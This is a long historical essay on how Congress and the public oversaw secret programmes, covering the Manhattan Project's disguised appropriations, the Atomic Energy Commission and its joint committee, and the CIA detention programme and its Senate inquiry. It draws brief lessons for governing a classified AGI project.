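The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law. In late 1942 Bush asked Roosevelt for $400 million to turn a feasibility study into a weapons programme. The historian Alex Wellerstein's blog post *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Restricted Data, 2011) treats this as the first big request for a nuclear "black budget", meaning money that officials hide from most of the legislators who vote for it. Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December, and its cost eventually passed $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, quotes Groves's figures of about $2.3 billion allocated and $2.191 billion spent by the end of 1946.

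At first the War Department, a forerunner of the Department of Defense, paid for the Manhattan Project from broad budget headings that Congress had already funded, chiefly "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". This formally satisfied the Constitution, because Congress had voted the sums, but the members who voted did not know the money was for the project.

Groves let people, including members of Congress, know only what their work required. But by early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to obtain without asking Congress. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reports that Roosevelt then told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February the three met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, in his office with the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority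 leader, Joseph Martin. Stimson gave the project's history, its cost so far and the total he expected. Bush explained the science and how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall described its place in the plan for winning the war. In June four senators received much the same briefing, without Marshall: the majority leader, Alben Barkley, the minority leader, Wallace White, and the two senior members of the military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

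All seven agreed to help. According to Groves's account, which Pry reproduces, Rayburn would learn in advance where the request was in the bill and tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. In an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* (2024), the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson said that $800 million went through under "expediting production". She searched the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody asking about it.

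The common claim that Congress knew nothing is therefore wrong. Pry traces one version of it to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Historians have had the correct account since Groves published his in 1962, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not to Do History by the New York Times* (2024) includes the historian Barton Bernstein's complaint that the Times had presented the story as a discovery. Seven of the 531 members of Congress, four Democrats and three Republicans, knew what the bomb was and what it would cost, so the opposition party had a real chance to object. But all seven had promised silence, which kept them from consulting colleagues or an independent scientist, and everything they knew came from the officials who wanted the money.

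### The members who asked

Truman nearly found out about the project in 1943, when he chaired a Senate committee investigating waste in defence contracts. Its staff had begun asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building its plutonium works. On 17 June Stimson telephoned Truman and asked him to leave the site alone. According to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for what happened there, which left oversight of the site to the official Truman was supposed to oversee.

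Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. Edmondson describes him as a persistent investigator of military waste who paid for his own trips to Army sites. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, described the dispute in *Manhattan district*, a memorandum to Stimson dated 25 February 1945. He wrote that he had recently told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had already cost $1.2 billion, and had declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Engel told Patterson on 24 February that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more, because an appropriator had a duty to ask what the money was for. Patterson replied that this was the department's most secret project and that he did not know its nature himself. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of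 spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

Stimson also promised Engel a visit, and in May 1945 Engel and four other House appropriators spent two days at the uranium plants in Tennessee with Groves as their guide. They came home convinced that the project had used its money well. Engel had won more concessions than anyone else in Congress outside the leadership, but by then the government had already spent most of the money.

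Censorship also kept newspapers from informing the public about the project. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, and the project's own staff eventually monitored some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Late that year a Washington Post columnist reported that Truman's committee was about to look into a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State. The censors had the item withdrawn before it spread far.

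### What the new president knew

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, when Truman had been vice president for twelve weeks. Stimson mentioned the project to Truman shortly afterwards but gave few details. On 24 April he asked for a meeting on "a highly secret matter" (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945), and the next day he and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing. Groves brought a paper, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), in which he estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the paper was 23 pages long and the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and said he did not like reading papers.

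Truman became president less than four months before Hiroshima, and historians dispute how far he controlled the bombing. Groves said in an interview around 1963 that people wrongly imagined a formal paper in which the president ordered it. On 25 July 1945 Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Wellerstein takes the entry at face value and concludes that Truman misunderstood the plan, though he says most scholars read it differently. If he is right, the only elected person in the chain of command approved a different attack from the one his officers carried out. It is also unclear whether Roosevelt or Truman approved the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July. When the Department of Energy asked, Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, found that the existing histories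 gave no sign that the question of approval had reached either man.

Truman's control is much clearer after the attack on Nagasaki. On 10 August Groves reported that another bomb would be ready within days, and Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Once he understood what was about to happen and gave an order, the military obeyed.

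### The defence of wartime secrecy

In 1942 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a public debate in Congress would have revealed to Germany that Americans thought an atomic bomb was possible. This was a good reason to keep the secret from the full Congress of 531 members and their staffs, but a weaker reason to tell no congressional leader until nearly fourteen months after Roosevelt approved the full programme. By February 1943, a year before Rayburn was briefed, American counterintelligence already knew that Soviet agents were getting information from the project's laboratory at Berkeley. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had also established that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. That removed Roosevelt's original reason for the project, but the work continued, and most members of Congress contributed to that decision only by voting for more money whose purpose was still disguised.

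A second defence relies on elections. Voters gave Roosevelt a fourth term in November 1944, but they could not have judged a project they had never heard of. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of the bombing, though it measured only popularity. Truman's victory in 1948 is better evidence because voters by then knew he had used the bomb, but Ostrogorski's paradox applies to that election too.

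Bush offered a more interesting defence in his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men*, which Pry quotes at length. He argued that politicians succeed by judging whom they can trust, and that Congress gave the project billions because its members trusted their leaders, who trusted Stimson. This fairly describes how most legislators handle subjects they do not understand. But a dishonest secretary of war could have obtained the money just as easily, and nobody outside the department could have detected the dishonesty.

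The government disclosed a great deal. Six days after Hiroshima it released the Smyth Report, an unclassified account of how the project had made the bomb, and Congress began hearings within two months. Disclosure let Congress decide what to do with atomic energy from then on, but it came too late to give Congress a say over the bomb's first use. Disclosure after the fact would help less with an AGI project whose worst effects were permanent.

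### Military or civilian control

The project's leaders did not expect wartime methods to continue in peacetime. A committee under Stimson had prepared legislation, and in October 1945 the War Department sent Congress H.R. 4280, which historians usually call the May–Johnson bill. It proposed a part-time commission of nine, on which serving officers could sit, and a powerful full-time administrator. Representative Charles Clason asked Groves whether the bill would put Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations", and Groves said yes. Other members objected that exclusive federal control of the energy source of the future would give the White House too much power over the country's development, an objection that also applies to a government AGI project today.

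Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill, chiefly because they feared military control and harsh secrecy rules, and Truman dropped his support. The Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, who introduced a rival bill in December 1945. The military still gained some influence after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Senator Arthur Vandenberg secured an amendment that gave the armed services a liaison committee with a right to information and a route of appeal. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the project's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947.

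The Act gave the commission sole ownership of material that could fuel a bomb and sole control of the plants that made it, though the commission usually hired companies and universities to operate them. The president nominated its five full-time civilian commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection resembles the one the Supreme Court removed from Federal Trade Commission members in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so a similar commission today would probably lose it.

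Senators used their new power immediately when Truman nominated David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, as the first chairman. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, documents the hearings in early 1947, which turned into a long fight in which Senators Robert Taft and Styles Bridges opposed him. The Senate confirmed him in April by 50 votes to 31. It was the first time that elected representatives had publicly questioned the person who would be in charge of the bomb. Civilians also controlled the weapons themselves. The armed services began pressing for custody of the bombs in 1947, and Truman refused in July 1948, although later presidents gradually handed them over.

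### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress also created a committee of its own under the Act. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. Its powers were unusual in several ways:

- The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", whether or not anyone had thought to ask a question. From 1954 the Department of Defense had a similar duty on atomic matters.
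- Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to the committee, in both chambers. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to send legislation to the floor.
- Its members usually also sat on the conference that reconciled the House and Senate versions, so the same people shaped a bill from beginning to end.
- After 1954 it gradually gained the power to authorise the commission's spending each year, and the executive had to submit certain agreements with foreign countries to it before they took effect.

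The committee soon used its access to get a secret wartime agreement with Britain changed. In 1943 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed at Quebec that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Congress did not know of this promise when it passed the 1946 Act, which cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain. When officials told committee members about it in May 1947, Vandenberg was appalled that a foreign government could veto an American decision to use the bomb. By January 1948 the State Department had negotiated the veto away. During the war, no member of Congress had been in a position to win such a change.

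Critics thought the committee was too close to the commission. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal described a committee so powerful that it took over much of the executive's role in setting policy. A committee that helps make policy has little reason to expose that policy's faults. Pry, who admires Congress's part in building the nuclear arsenal, provides some of the critics' best evidence. In December 1945 McMahon, chairing the earlier special committee, was already urging the Navy to plan for atomic war at sea without waiting for its own tests of what the bomb did to ships. Later, the joint committee's sharpest quarrels with the commission were often about whether the commission was building reactors fast enough.

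Secrecy made this closeness worse. Most other members of Congress could not check what the committee told them, so they deferred to it, and its members gained influence as the programme grew. In the mid-1960s commission staff and contractors found that the worst possible reactor accident could do more damage than the commission had publicly estimated in 1957. The commission told the committee but did not release the study until 1973. In 1974 Congress split the commission into a safety regulator and a research agency because the same body had been promoting and regulating nuclear power. It abolished the joint committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

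### Secret from the moment it exists

The 1946 Act made information about atomic energy secret by default, whereas for most subjects an official has to decide that a piece of information is secret. It defined "restricted data" to include all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the material for them and on using that material for power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The maximum penalty for disclosing it with intent to injure the country was death.

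The rule could reach writing based largely on public information. In 1950 Scientific American printed an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the commission made the magazine destroy 3,000 copies and cut some passages, although much of the material was already public. In 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive, a small magazine, from publishing an article on the bomb's design, which a journalist had worked out largely from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September, after newspapers had published similar information.

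The most important debate it restricted was about the hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In October the commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the new weapon. Most of them warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". The commissioners opposed the programme three to two. McMahon and most of the joint committee strongly supported it, and McMahon wrote to Truman that catastrophe was all but certain if the Russians got the weapon first.

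The public learned only by accident that the government was considering a hydrogen bomb. On 1 November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a committee member who had sponsored the War Department's bill in 1945, mentioned on a television programme about atomic secrecy that scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the existing one. Truman demanded that the leaks stop. On 31 January 1950 he met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice, then announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The scientists' report stayed secret until 1974.

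Truman had the right to decide, and a full public debate might well have reached the same result, since most Americans feared a Soviet monopoly. But people outside government could not weigh the strongest arguments against the hydrogen bomb because they had no access to them. Dissent also became riskier for insiders. In November 1953 William Borden, who had recently left his post as the joint committee's executive director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The charges that followed included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and in June 1954 the commission voted four to one to withdraw his clearance, so he could no longer see the material he would need to argue his case.

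### How each phase scores

| Test | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Commission and joint committee, 1947–77 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Partial: an elected president and properly appointed officials, but no statute for the project and disguised appropriations | Strong: a statute that Congress debated in public, and commissioners whom the Senate confirmed |
| Information | Very weak: seven members from 1944, a few more in 1945, and no public knowledge until Hiroshima | Strong for the 18 committee members, weak for the rest of Congress and the public |
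| Control | Weak in Congress, uncertain even for the president before August 1945 | Strong in law, though the committee more often pushed the programme on than held it back |
| Removal | Strong on paper, but voters could not punish decisions they had not heard of | Mixed: the president could not dismiss commissioners at will, but voters could replace him and the committee's members |

The scores for removal are the most open to argument. On Chief Justice Roberts's theory, the wartime arrangement scores higher, because Roosevelt or Truman could have dismissed Groves at any time for any reason. In practice this gave the public almost no control, because most voters did not know about his project. The commissioners were harder for the president to remove, but far more people knew what they were doing and could demand that he act.

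The second phase also weakens the claim that Congress is too slow for a technological race. The United States tested its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, less than three years after Truman's announcement, while the commission kept a committee of 18 members of Congress informed, as the law required. The episode shows that a secret weapons programme can keep to a demanding schedule while elected members of both parties know its purpose. However, the committee shared the executive's urgency, so the episode does not show how quickly the programme would have moved under a committee that wanted to stop it.

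## The CIA detention programme and oversight behind classification

Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, as it was setting up the committees that now oversee the intelligence agencies. The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed a year later, after newspapers had revealed that the CIA was spying on Americans at home. Until then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, a few armed services subcommittees were nominally responsible for the CIA and generally trusted it to regulate itself.

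The CIA's detention and interrogation programme, which began in 2002 and ended in January 2009, is the best-documented test of the newer committees. Senate staff later read more than six million pages of CIA records about it. The programme matters for AGI because a classified AGI project would come under much the same rules.

### Who may see a secret

In August 2025 most classification still rested on an order that President Obama had signed, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office is part of the National Archives and inspects how agencies handle secrets. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority may first decide that information is secret, and 1,661 officials held that authority in 2024. Anyone who then writes a document based on the information must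 mark it secret too. In 2016 officials made 39,240 first-time decisions and about 55.2 million follow-on ones, according to Price (2017) in *National Archives*, citing the office's report for that year.

The last public count of clearances is several years old. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) gives 4.2 million people eligible for classified information in 2019, of whom 2.9 million had access to it. Congress requires the count, but the public saw it only after the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The cost of the classification system is also unknown. An official estimate for 2017 was over $18.39 billion, according to infoDOCKET (2018). Agencies have since told the Information Security Oversight Office that they spent $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million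 in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell how much of the change was real.

Officials inside the system say it keeps too much secret. The inspectors examined nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify and found faults in eight. In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board complained in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that the government was still withholding seventeen 9/11 Commission interview transcripts, although the commission had wanted them released.

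Government lawyers often trace the president's power over classification to the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Egan, a labourer, lost his job when the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Court held that an employment board could not review the Navy's reasons for the denial, and added that the president's authority over secrets comes primarily from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress reviewed more than 180 later rulings and concluded that judges and officials had often misread the case, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). The dispute was about the meaning of one statute, and the Court said judges usually defer to the executive unless "Congress specifically has provided otherwise". On Fisher's reading, Congress could write its own rules for classified AI, as it did for atomic secrets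 in 1946.

### What an overseer may do

A covert action is an operation in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must first sign a written "finding" that the operation is necessary, and a finding cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or a statute. The president must also keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including failures and illegal acts (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also used the phrase "fully and currently informed".

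The president may tell only the Gang of Eight about a covert action if he judges that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests require it. By custom, agencies also brief a "Gang of Four", the leaders of the two intelligence committees, on some sensitive activities that are not covert actions, mainly intelligence collection. No statute provides for these briefings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*. The Department of Defense's special access programmes limit secrets to a named list of people, even among those with clearances. The defence secretary can waive the normal reports to Congress on the most sensitive of these programmes.

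| Kind of secret | Who learns of it | What they may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence work | Members of both intelligence committees and their cleared staff | Take notes that stay in secure rooms, call officials to closed hearings, write limits into the yearly authorisation bill |
| Covert action with normal notice | The same people, normally before it starts | The same, and urge the president to drop it |
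| Covert action with limited notice | The Gang of Eight | Object in private, or oppose funds without telling colleagues why |
| Special access programme | The armed services committees and defence appropriators, at least 30 days before it starts | Question officials, cut or restrict money |
| Waived special access programme | The chair and senior minority member of each of those four committees | Object in private, or oppose funds without telling colleagues why |
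| Evidence under the state secrets privilege | A judge, who may decide not to look at it | Reject the claim, exclude the evidence or dismiss the case |

Defenders of the restricted briefings argue that eight senior members of Congress can take their concerns straight to the president and use the budget against him if he ignores them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. But cutting funds takes a majority, and the eight cannot tell the other members what they would be voting against. Representative Jane Harman, who received such briefings, complained in 2006 that members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or talk to committee colleagues about what they heard, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*.

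The Federation of American Scientists reported that when the House committee tried to widen the briefings in 2009, the White House suggested that Obama would veto the bill. Congress settled for a smaller reform in 2010. The president must now explain in writing why a briefing is limited, give the rest of each committee a general description, and reconsider the limit after 180 days.

Members of Congress can reveal secrets in the chamber without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects anything they say there, though their colleagues can still punish them. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to put the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, on the public record at a subcommittee hearing. Under rules adopted in 1976, the Senate can also vote to publish a secret over the president's objection, but it has never done so.

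Courts offer even less help, because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over an Air Force crash, and accepted the government's claim though no judge had read the accident report. Decades later a victim's daughter found the declassified report. It described poor maintenance and contained little about secret equipment, but an appeals court refused to reopen the case. The privilege can protect companies too. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit by five men who accused Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of planning the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. An AI company working on a classified contract might get the same protection, and a customer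 or competitor who sued it could lose before seeing any evidence.

### The programme and its overseers

On 17 September 2001 President George W. Bush signed a memorandum that let the CIA capture and detain people who threatened Americans with violence. The memorandum did not mention interrogation, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). In July 2002, after capturing a man called Abu Zubaydah, the CIA asked the Justice Department to approve a set of coercive techniques. Two contract psychologists, neither of whom had ever interrogated anyone, had based them on a military course that prepares troops for capture. On 1 August the department's lawyers approved ten techniques, relying on the CIA's account of the facts. The techniques included waterboarding, which causes a sensation of drowning,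 and keeping prisoners awake, in some cases for as long as 180 hours.

The CIA held at least 119 people and used the techniques on at least 39. The committee's staff worked out from the records when each group of overseers first learned about the programme:

| First briefing | Who learned | How far the programme had gone |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | Leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees | The CIA had already used the techniques |
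| After a detainee's death in November 2002 | The CIA's own inspector general | At least 22 people held at two sites |
| September 2003 | The secretaries of state and defence, on programme specifics | More than a year of use |
| April 2006, according to CIA records | President Bush, on the specific techniques | 38 of the 39 people had undergone them |
| 6 September 2006 | The rest of the Senate committee, on the day Bush acknowledged the programme in public | 117 of the 119 people already held |

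The committee's Republican minority attributed the timing of the first briefing to Congress's August recess. The CIA began using the techniques during the recess, then briefed the House leaders on 4 September and the Senate leaders on 27 September, according to a passage that the blog emptywheel (2014) reproduces. The recess accounts for several weeks of delay, but the CIA had asked for legal approval in July, when Congress was still sitting.

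The early briefings did not work as oversight. The Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014) recounts that when Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, asked for more information, CIA officials put off further briefings until January 2003, when they knew he would leave the committee. Harman wrote to the CIA in February 2003 to ask whether the president had approved the techniques. The CIA's general counsel replied that she could fairly assume the executive branch had dealt with matters of policy, which did not answer her question.

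Nobody can now establish what the leaders heard in September 2002. Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, said in 2009 that the CIA had told her it was not using waterboarding. Porter Goss, the Republican chairman, who had since served as CIA director, said that the members present fully understood what the CIA was doing. The CIA's list of briefings was also unreliable. Graham checked his detailed notebooks for the four dates on which the CIA said it had briefed him, and the CIA accepted that three of the meetings had not happened. Without agreed minutes, voters could not tell whether their representatives had consented, objected or misunderstood.

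While most of the committee could not get answers, CIA officials were giving selected journalists classified details about the programme's supposed successes. A senior counterterrorism official told a colleague in 2005 that "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered", and worried that Congress would read bad coverage and cut the agency's powers. Michael Hayden, a later CIA director, told foreign ambassadors that every committee member was fully briefed and that "This is America's program", although several senators had written letters criticising it.

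John D. Rockefeller IV, the committee's senior Democrat from 2003, tried to start an investigation. The CIA refused him more than 100 documents in 2005, according to his *Additional Views*. After the full committee learned of the programme, Congress passed a bill in February 2008 limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's published field manual. Bush vetoed it on 8 March, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. Overriding a veto takes more votes than removing a president, because the House can impeach by a simple majority, while the Senate needs two-thirds for either.

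### The inquiry and the dispute over its computers

In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. The Senate Intelligence Committee looked into the destruction, and in March 2009 voted 14 to 1 to examine the whole programme. The CIA insisted that committee staff read its documents in a building it leased, on computers it supplied. After the attorney general widened a criminal investigation later that year, the CIA would no longer make its officers appear for interviews, and the committee's Republicans withdrew for that reason.

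The committee approved a study of more than 6,700 pages in December 2012, and the CIA replied the following June. By then the lead investigator, Daniel Jones, had found an internal CIA review among the files on the computers. The review, prepared for an earlier director, Leon Panetta, had reached many of the same conclusions as Jones. *A constitutional crisis* (Ackerman, 2016) describes how Jones locked parts of it in the committee's safe without telling the CIA. When the CIA realised that the committee had the review, its officers searched the staff's side of the computer network to find out how, and a CIA lawyer asked the Justice Department to consider charges against the staff.

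Dianne Feinstein, who now chaired the committee, accused the CIA of this in a Senate speech on 11 March 2014. John Brennan, the CIA director, rejected the accusation. In July the CIA's inspector general confirmed much of what she had said. Senator Ron Wyden said the CIA had "conducted an unauthorized search of Senate files", according to ZNetwork's *Yes, Admits CIA Chief, We Spied on Senate Panel Investigating Torture*. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The CIA had an argument, since it had not meant to hand over the review and Jones had broken the site's rules by removing it. A panel that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline for the officers who made the search, and The Intercept's *John Brennan's Latest Fuck You* (2015) dismissed the panel's report as a whitewash. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side.

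In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to seek release of the summary. Obama agreed, subject to redactions, and eight months of argument over them followed. On 9 December the committee published the summary of about 500 pages, its findings, additional views from six senators and the minority's dissent. The full study remains secret. Courts have held that it belongs to Congress and so falls outside the Freedom of Information Act, and in 2017 several agencies returned their copies to the Senate.

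Publication had effects that private briefings had not. In 2015 Congress put the field manual limit into law, addressing Feinstein's warning that a later president could cancel Obama's ban "with the stroke of a pen". Two former detainees and the family of the man who died sued the psychologists. The government did not use the state secrets privilege to block the case, and the psychologists settled in 2017.

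### The CIA's, the minority's and Bush's answers

Brennan accepted that the CIA had made mistakes, but denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled Congress, the executive branch or the public. Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014) reported his objection that the committee had interviewed no CIA officers. In his *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study* (2014), he added that the Justice Department had judged the techniques lawful and the Bush administration had authorised them. He thought detainees subjected to them had given useful intelligence, but told reporters two days later that nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it. In a covering memorandum to the CIA's response, which the CIA (2014) declassified alongside the study, he supported Obama's decision to end the programme.

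The committee defended its reliance on documents by noting that it had transcripts of earlier interviews with many of the officers. It also could not have compelled officers to speak while prosecutors were investigating them. That was a good reason not to interview them up to 2012, but the committee kept revising the study until April 2014 and could have held some interviews between 2012 and then.

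Six Republicans signed the minority views. They called the study a "prosecutor's brief", a phrase Brennan had used about an early version before he became director, according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). They also complained that it had cost more than $40 million, by the CIA's estimate, and made no recommendations. Susan Collins, a Republican who did not sign, shared their objection about interviews but concluded that the CIA had tortured some detainees. Stephen Preston, a former general counsel of the CIA, conceded at his confirmation hearing for a Pentagon post that the agency "fell well short" in informing Congress, according to Techdirt's *The Senate Is Sitting On A Devastating Report*.

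Bush's 2010 memoir contradicts the most surprising finding, that nobody from the CIA briefed him on the specific techniques before April 2006. He wrote that George Tenet, then the CIA director, described them to him in 2002 and that he rejected two as going too far. Dick Cheney, his vice president, also insisted that Bush had known and approved. The CIA cited the memoir in its 2013 response and admitted that its records were incomplete, but a former top CIA lawyer doubted Bush's account, according to BuzzFeed News' *Bush's Recollection Of Torture In Autobiography Conflicts With Senate Report*.

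Bush's account deserves some weight because he had little obvious reason to claim responsibility for something so controversial if he had not approved it. If he was right, an elected leader authorised the techniques, and the chain of command worked as Chief Justice Roberts's theory requires. But his White House kept two cabinet secretaries uninformed. According to a CIA email from July 2003, the White House feared that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, "would blow his stack" if he learned what was going on. If Bush was wrong, the only elected official with direct authority over the CIA did not know the specifics for nearly four years. A formal record of his decision would have settled whether he approved the techniques.

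### How the programme scores

The programme does moderately well on authorisation. An elected president signed the 2001 memorandum, and properly appointed officials ran the agency and approved the techniques. However, the memorandum did not cover interrogation, and Congress never passed a statute allowing it. Contractors also increasingly did the work. By 2008 they filled 85% of the jobs in the CIA unit responsible, and the psychologists' company had collected $81 million when the CIA ended its contract in 2009. For a time the psychologists helped to assess whether their own techniques were working.

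Overseers had very poor information about the programme until September 2006. The failure began inside the executive branch, where, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the CIA gave inaccurate accounts to the Justice Department, the White House and its own inspector general. After 2009 the committee's staff knew more about the programme than almost anyone in the government, but most of the public did not get a detailed account until 2014.

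Control was weak outside the CIA and uneven inside it. The committee found that interrogators had used the techniques on at least 17 people without authorisation from headquarters. The Supreme Court and a new president eventually changed the programme. The Court ruled in June 2006 that the Geneva Conventions protected such prisoners, and Obama issued his order in January 2009, two days after taking office. The speed of that order shows how much power a president has over an agency once he knows what to stop.

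On paper, the officials responsible could be removed throughout. Voters re-elected Bush in November 2004, after newspapers had reported some of the techniques but before he acknowledged the secret prisons. By the time he acknowledged them, he could not run again. In 2008 both main candidates opposed the techniques, so the election gave voters no choice on the issue. A criminal investigation ended in 2012 without charges. In 2018 the Senate voted 54 to 45 to confirm Gina Haspel, who had run one of the secret sites, as CIA director. Some Democrats complained that as acting director she had influence over which parts of her record the public could see.

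### Can voters authorise what they may not know?

Voters authorised a secret programme if authorisation means only that they chose the person who ordered it, but then it would be hard to say what they had authorised. The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed a more demanding standard in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies would fail if the public knew their details, yet citizens need details to hold officials to account. Thompson's solution was that a government may keep a policy secret if it publicly decides to do so. For example, citizens can debate whether the police should use undercover officers, for which crimes and under whose supervision, without learning any officer's name.

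The laws on covert action partly meet this condition, because Congress passed them in public and anyone can read them. But they describe covert action so generally that a voter who approved of them in 2000 would have had no idea they might lead to secret prisons. A broader public rule makes Thompson's condition easier to satisfy, but it also means the public has approved less. A stricter version of the condition would require officials to publish the kinds of act they may commit. When Bush vetoed the 2008 bill, he argued that enemies could train to resist any published method. That might justify hiding a particular technique, but Congress had just openly debated whether to bind the CIA to the field manual, without anyone having to reveal a detainee's location or an officer's identity.

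Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), doubted whether sharing secrets with overseers solves the problem. A committee that oversees an agency in secret also exercises power in secret, so citizens must trust its judgement just as they had to trust the agency's. The September 2002 briefings fit his description almost exactly. So does a report by the Senate committee on its own work, which, the Federation of American Scientists noted, did not address whether the committee's oversight had contributed to the agencies' abuses.

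Sagar thought that leaks often do more than official channels to expose wrongdoing, and this was true here. The Washington Post revealed the secret prisons in November 2005, and the report on the destroyed tapes led to the Senate inquiry. But he pointed out that nobody elects leakers, who may act from partisan or personal motives and may misjudge the harm. A leaker fails the authorisation test more clearly than a lab executive does. It would be hard to defend a classified AGI project on the grounds that, if it went wrong, someone would probably leak the evidence illegally.

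The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska defended some state secrets in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018). Campaigners for open government usually base the right to know on human rights or on what citizens need to take part in democracy. She argued that both foundations also limit the right. If publishing a document would get an informant killed, for example, the concern for human rights that supports disclosure also counts against it. Her argument justifies secrecy on democratic grounds, not just as a regrettable necessity for security. But it would protect much less than the CIA kept secret. It would allow the agency to conceal an informant's name, but not to withhold the programme's existence from thirteen elected members of a fifteen-member committee.

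For AGI, this reasoning would support hiding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, since anyone who stole them could use the model. It would not support hiding whom the model obeys, because citizens need to know that to judge the arrangement, and publishing it would not help a thief.

### The argument that career officials are in charge

Michael Glennon, a law professor who once worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, raised a deeper objection in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He argued that Obama kept many of the Bush security policies he had campaigned against because a network of several hundred senior military, intelligence, diplomatic and police officials sets policy, while the president, Congress and courts provide a mostly ceremonial front. He adapted the idea from Walter Bagehot, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Britain's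 monarchy impressed the public while its cabinet governed. If Glennon is right, the agencies' claim to legitimacy fails because elected leaders do not control the officials who act in their name.

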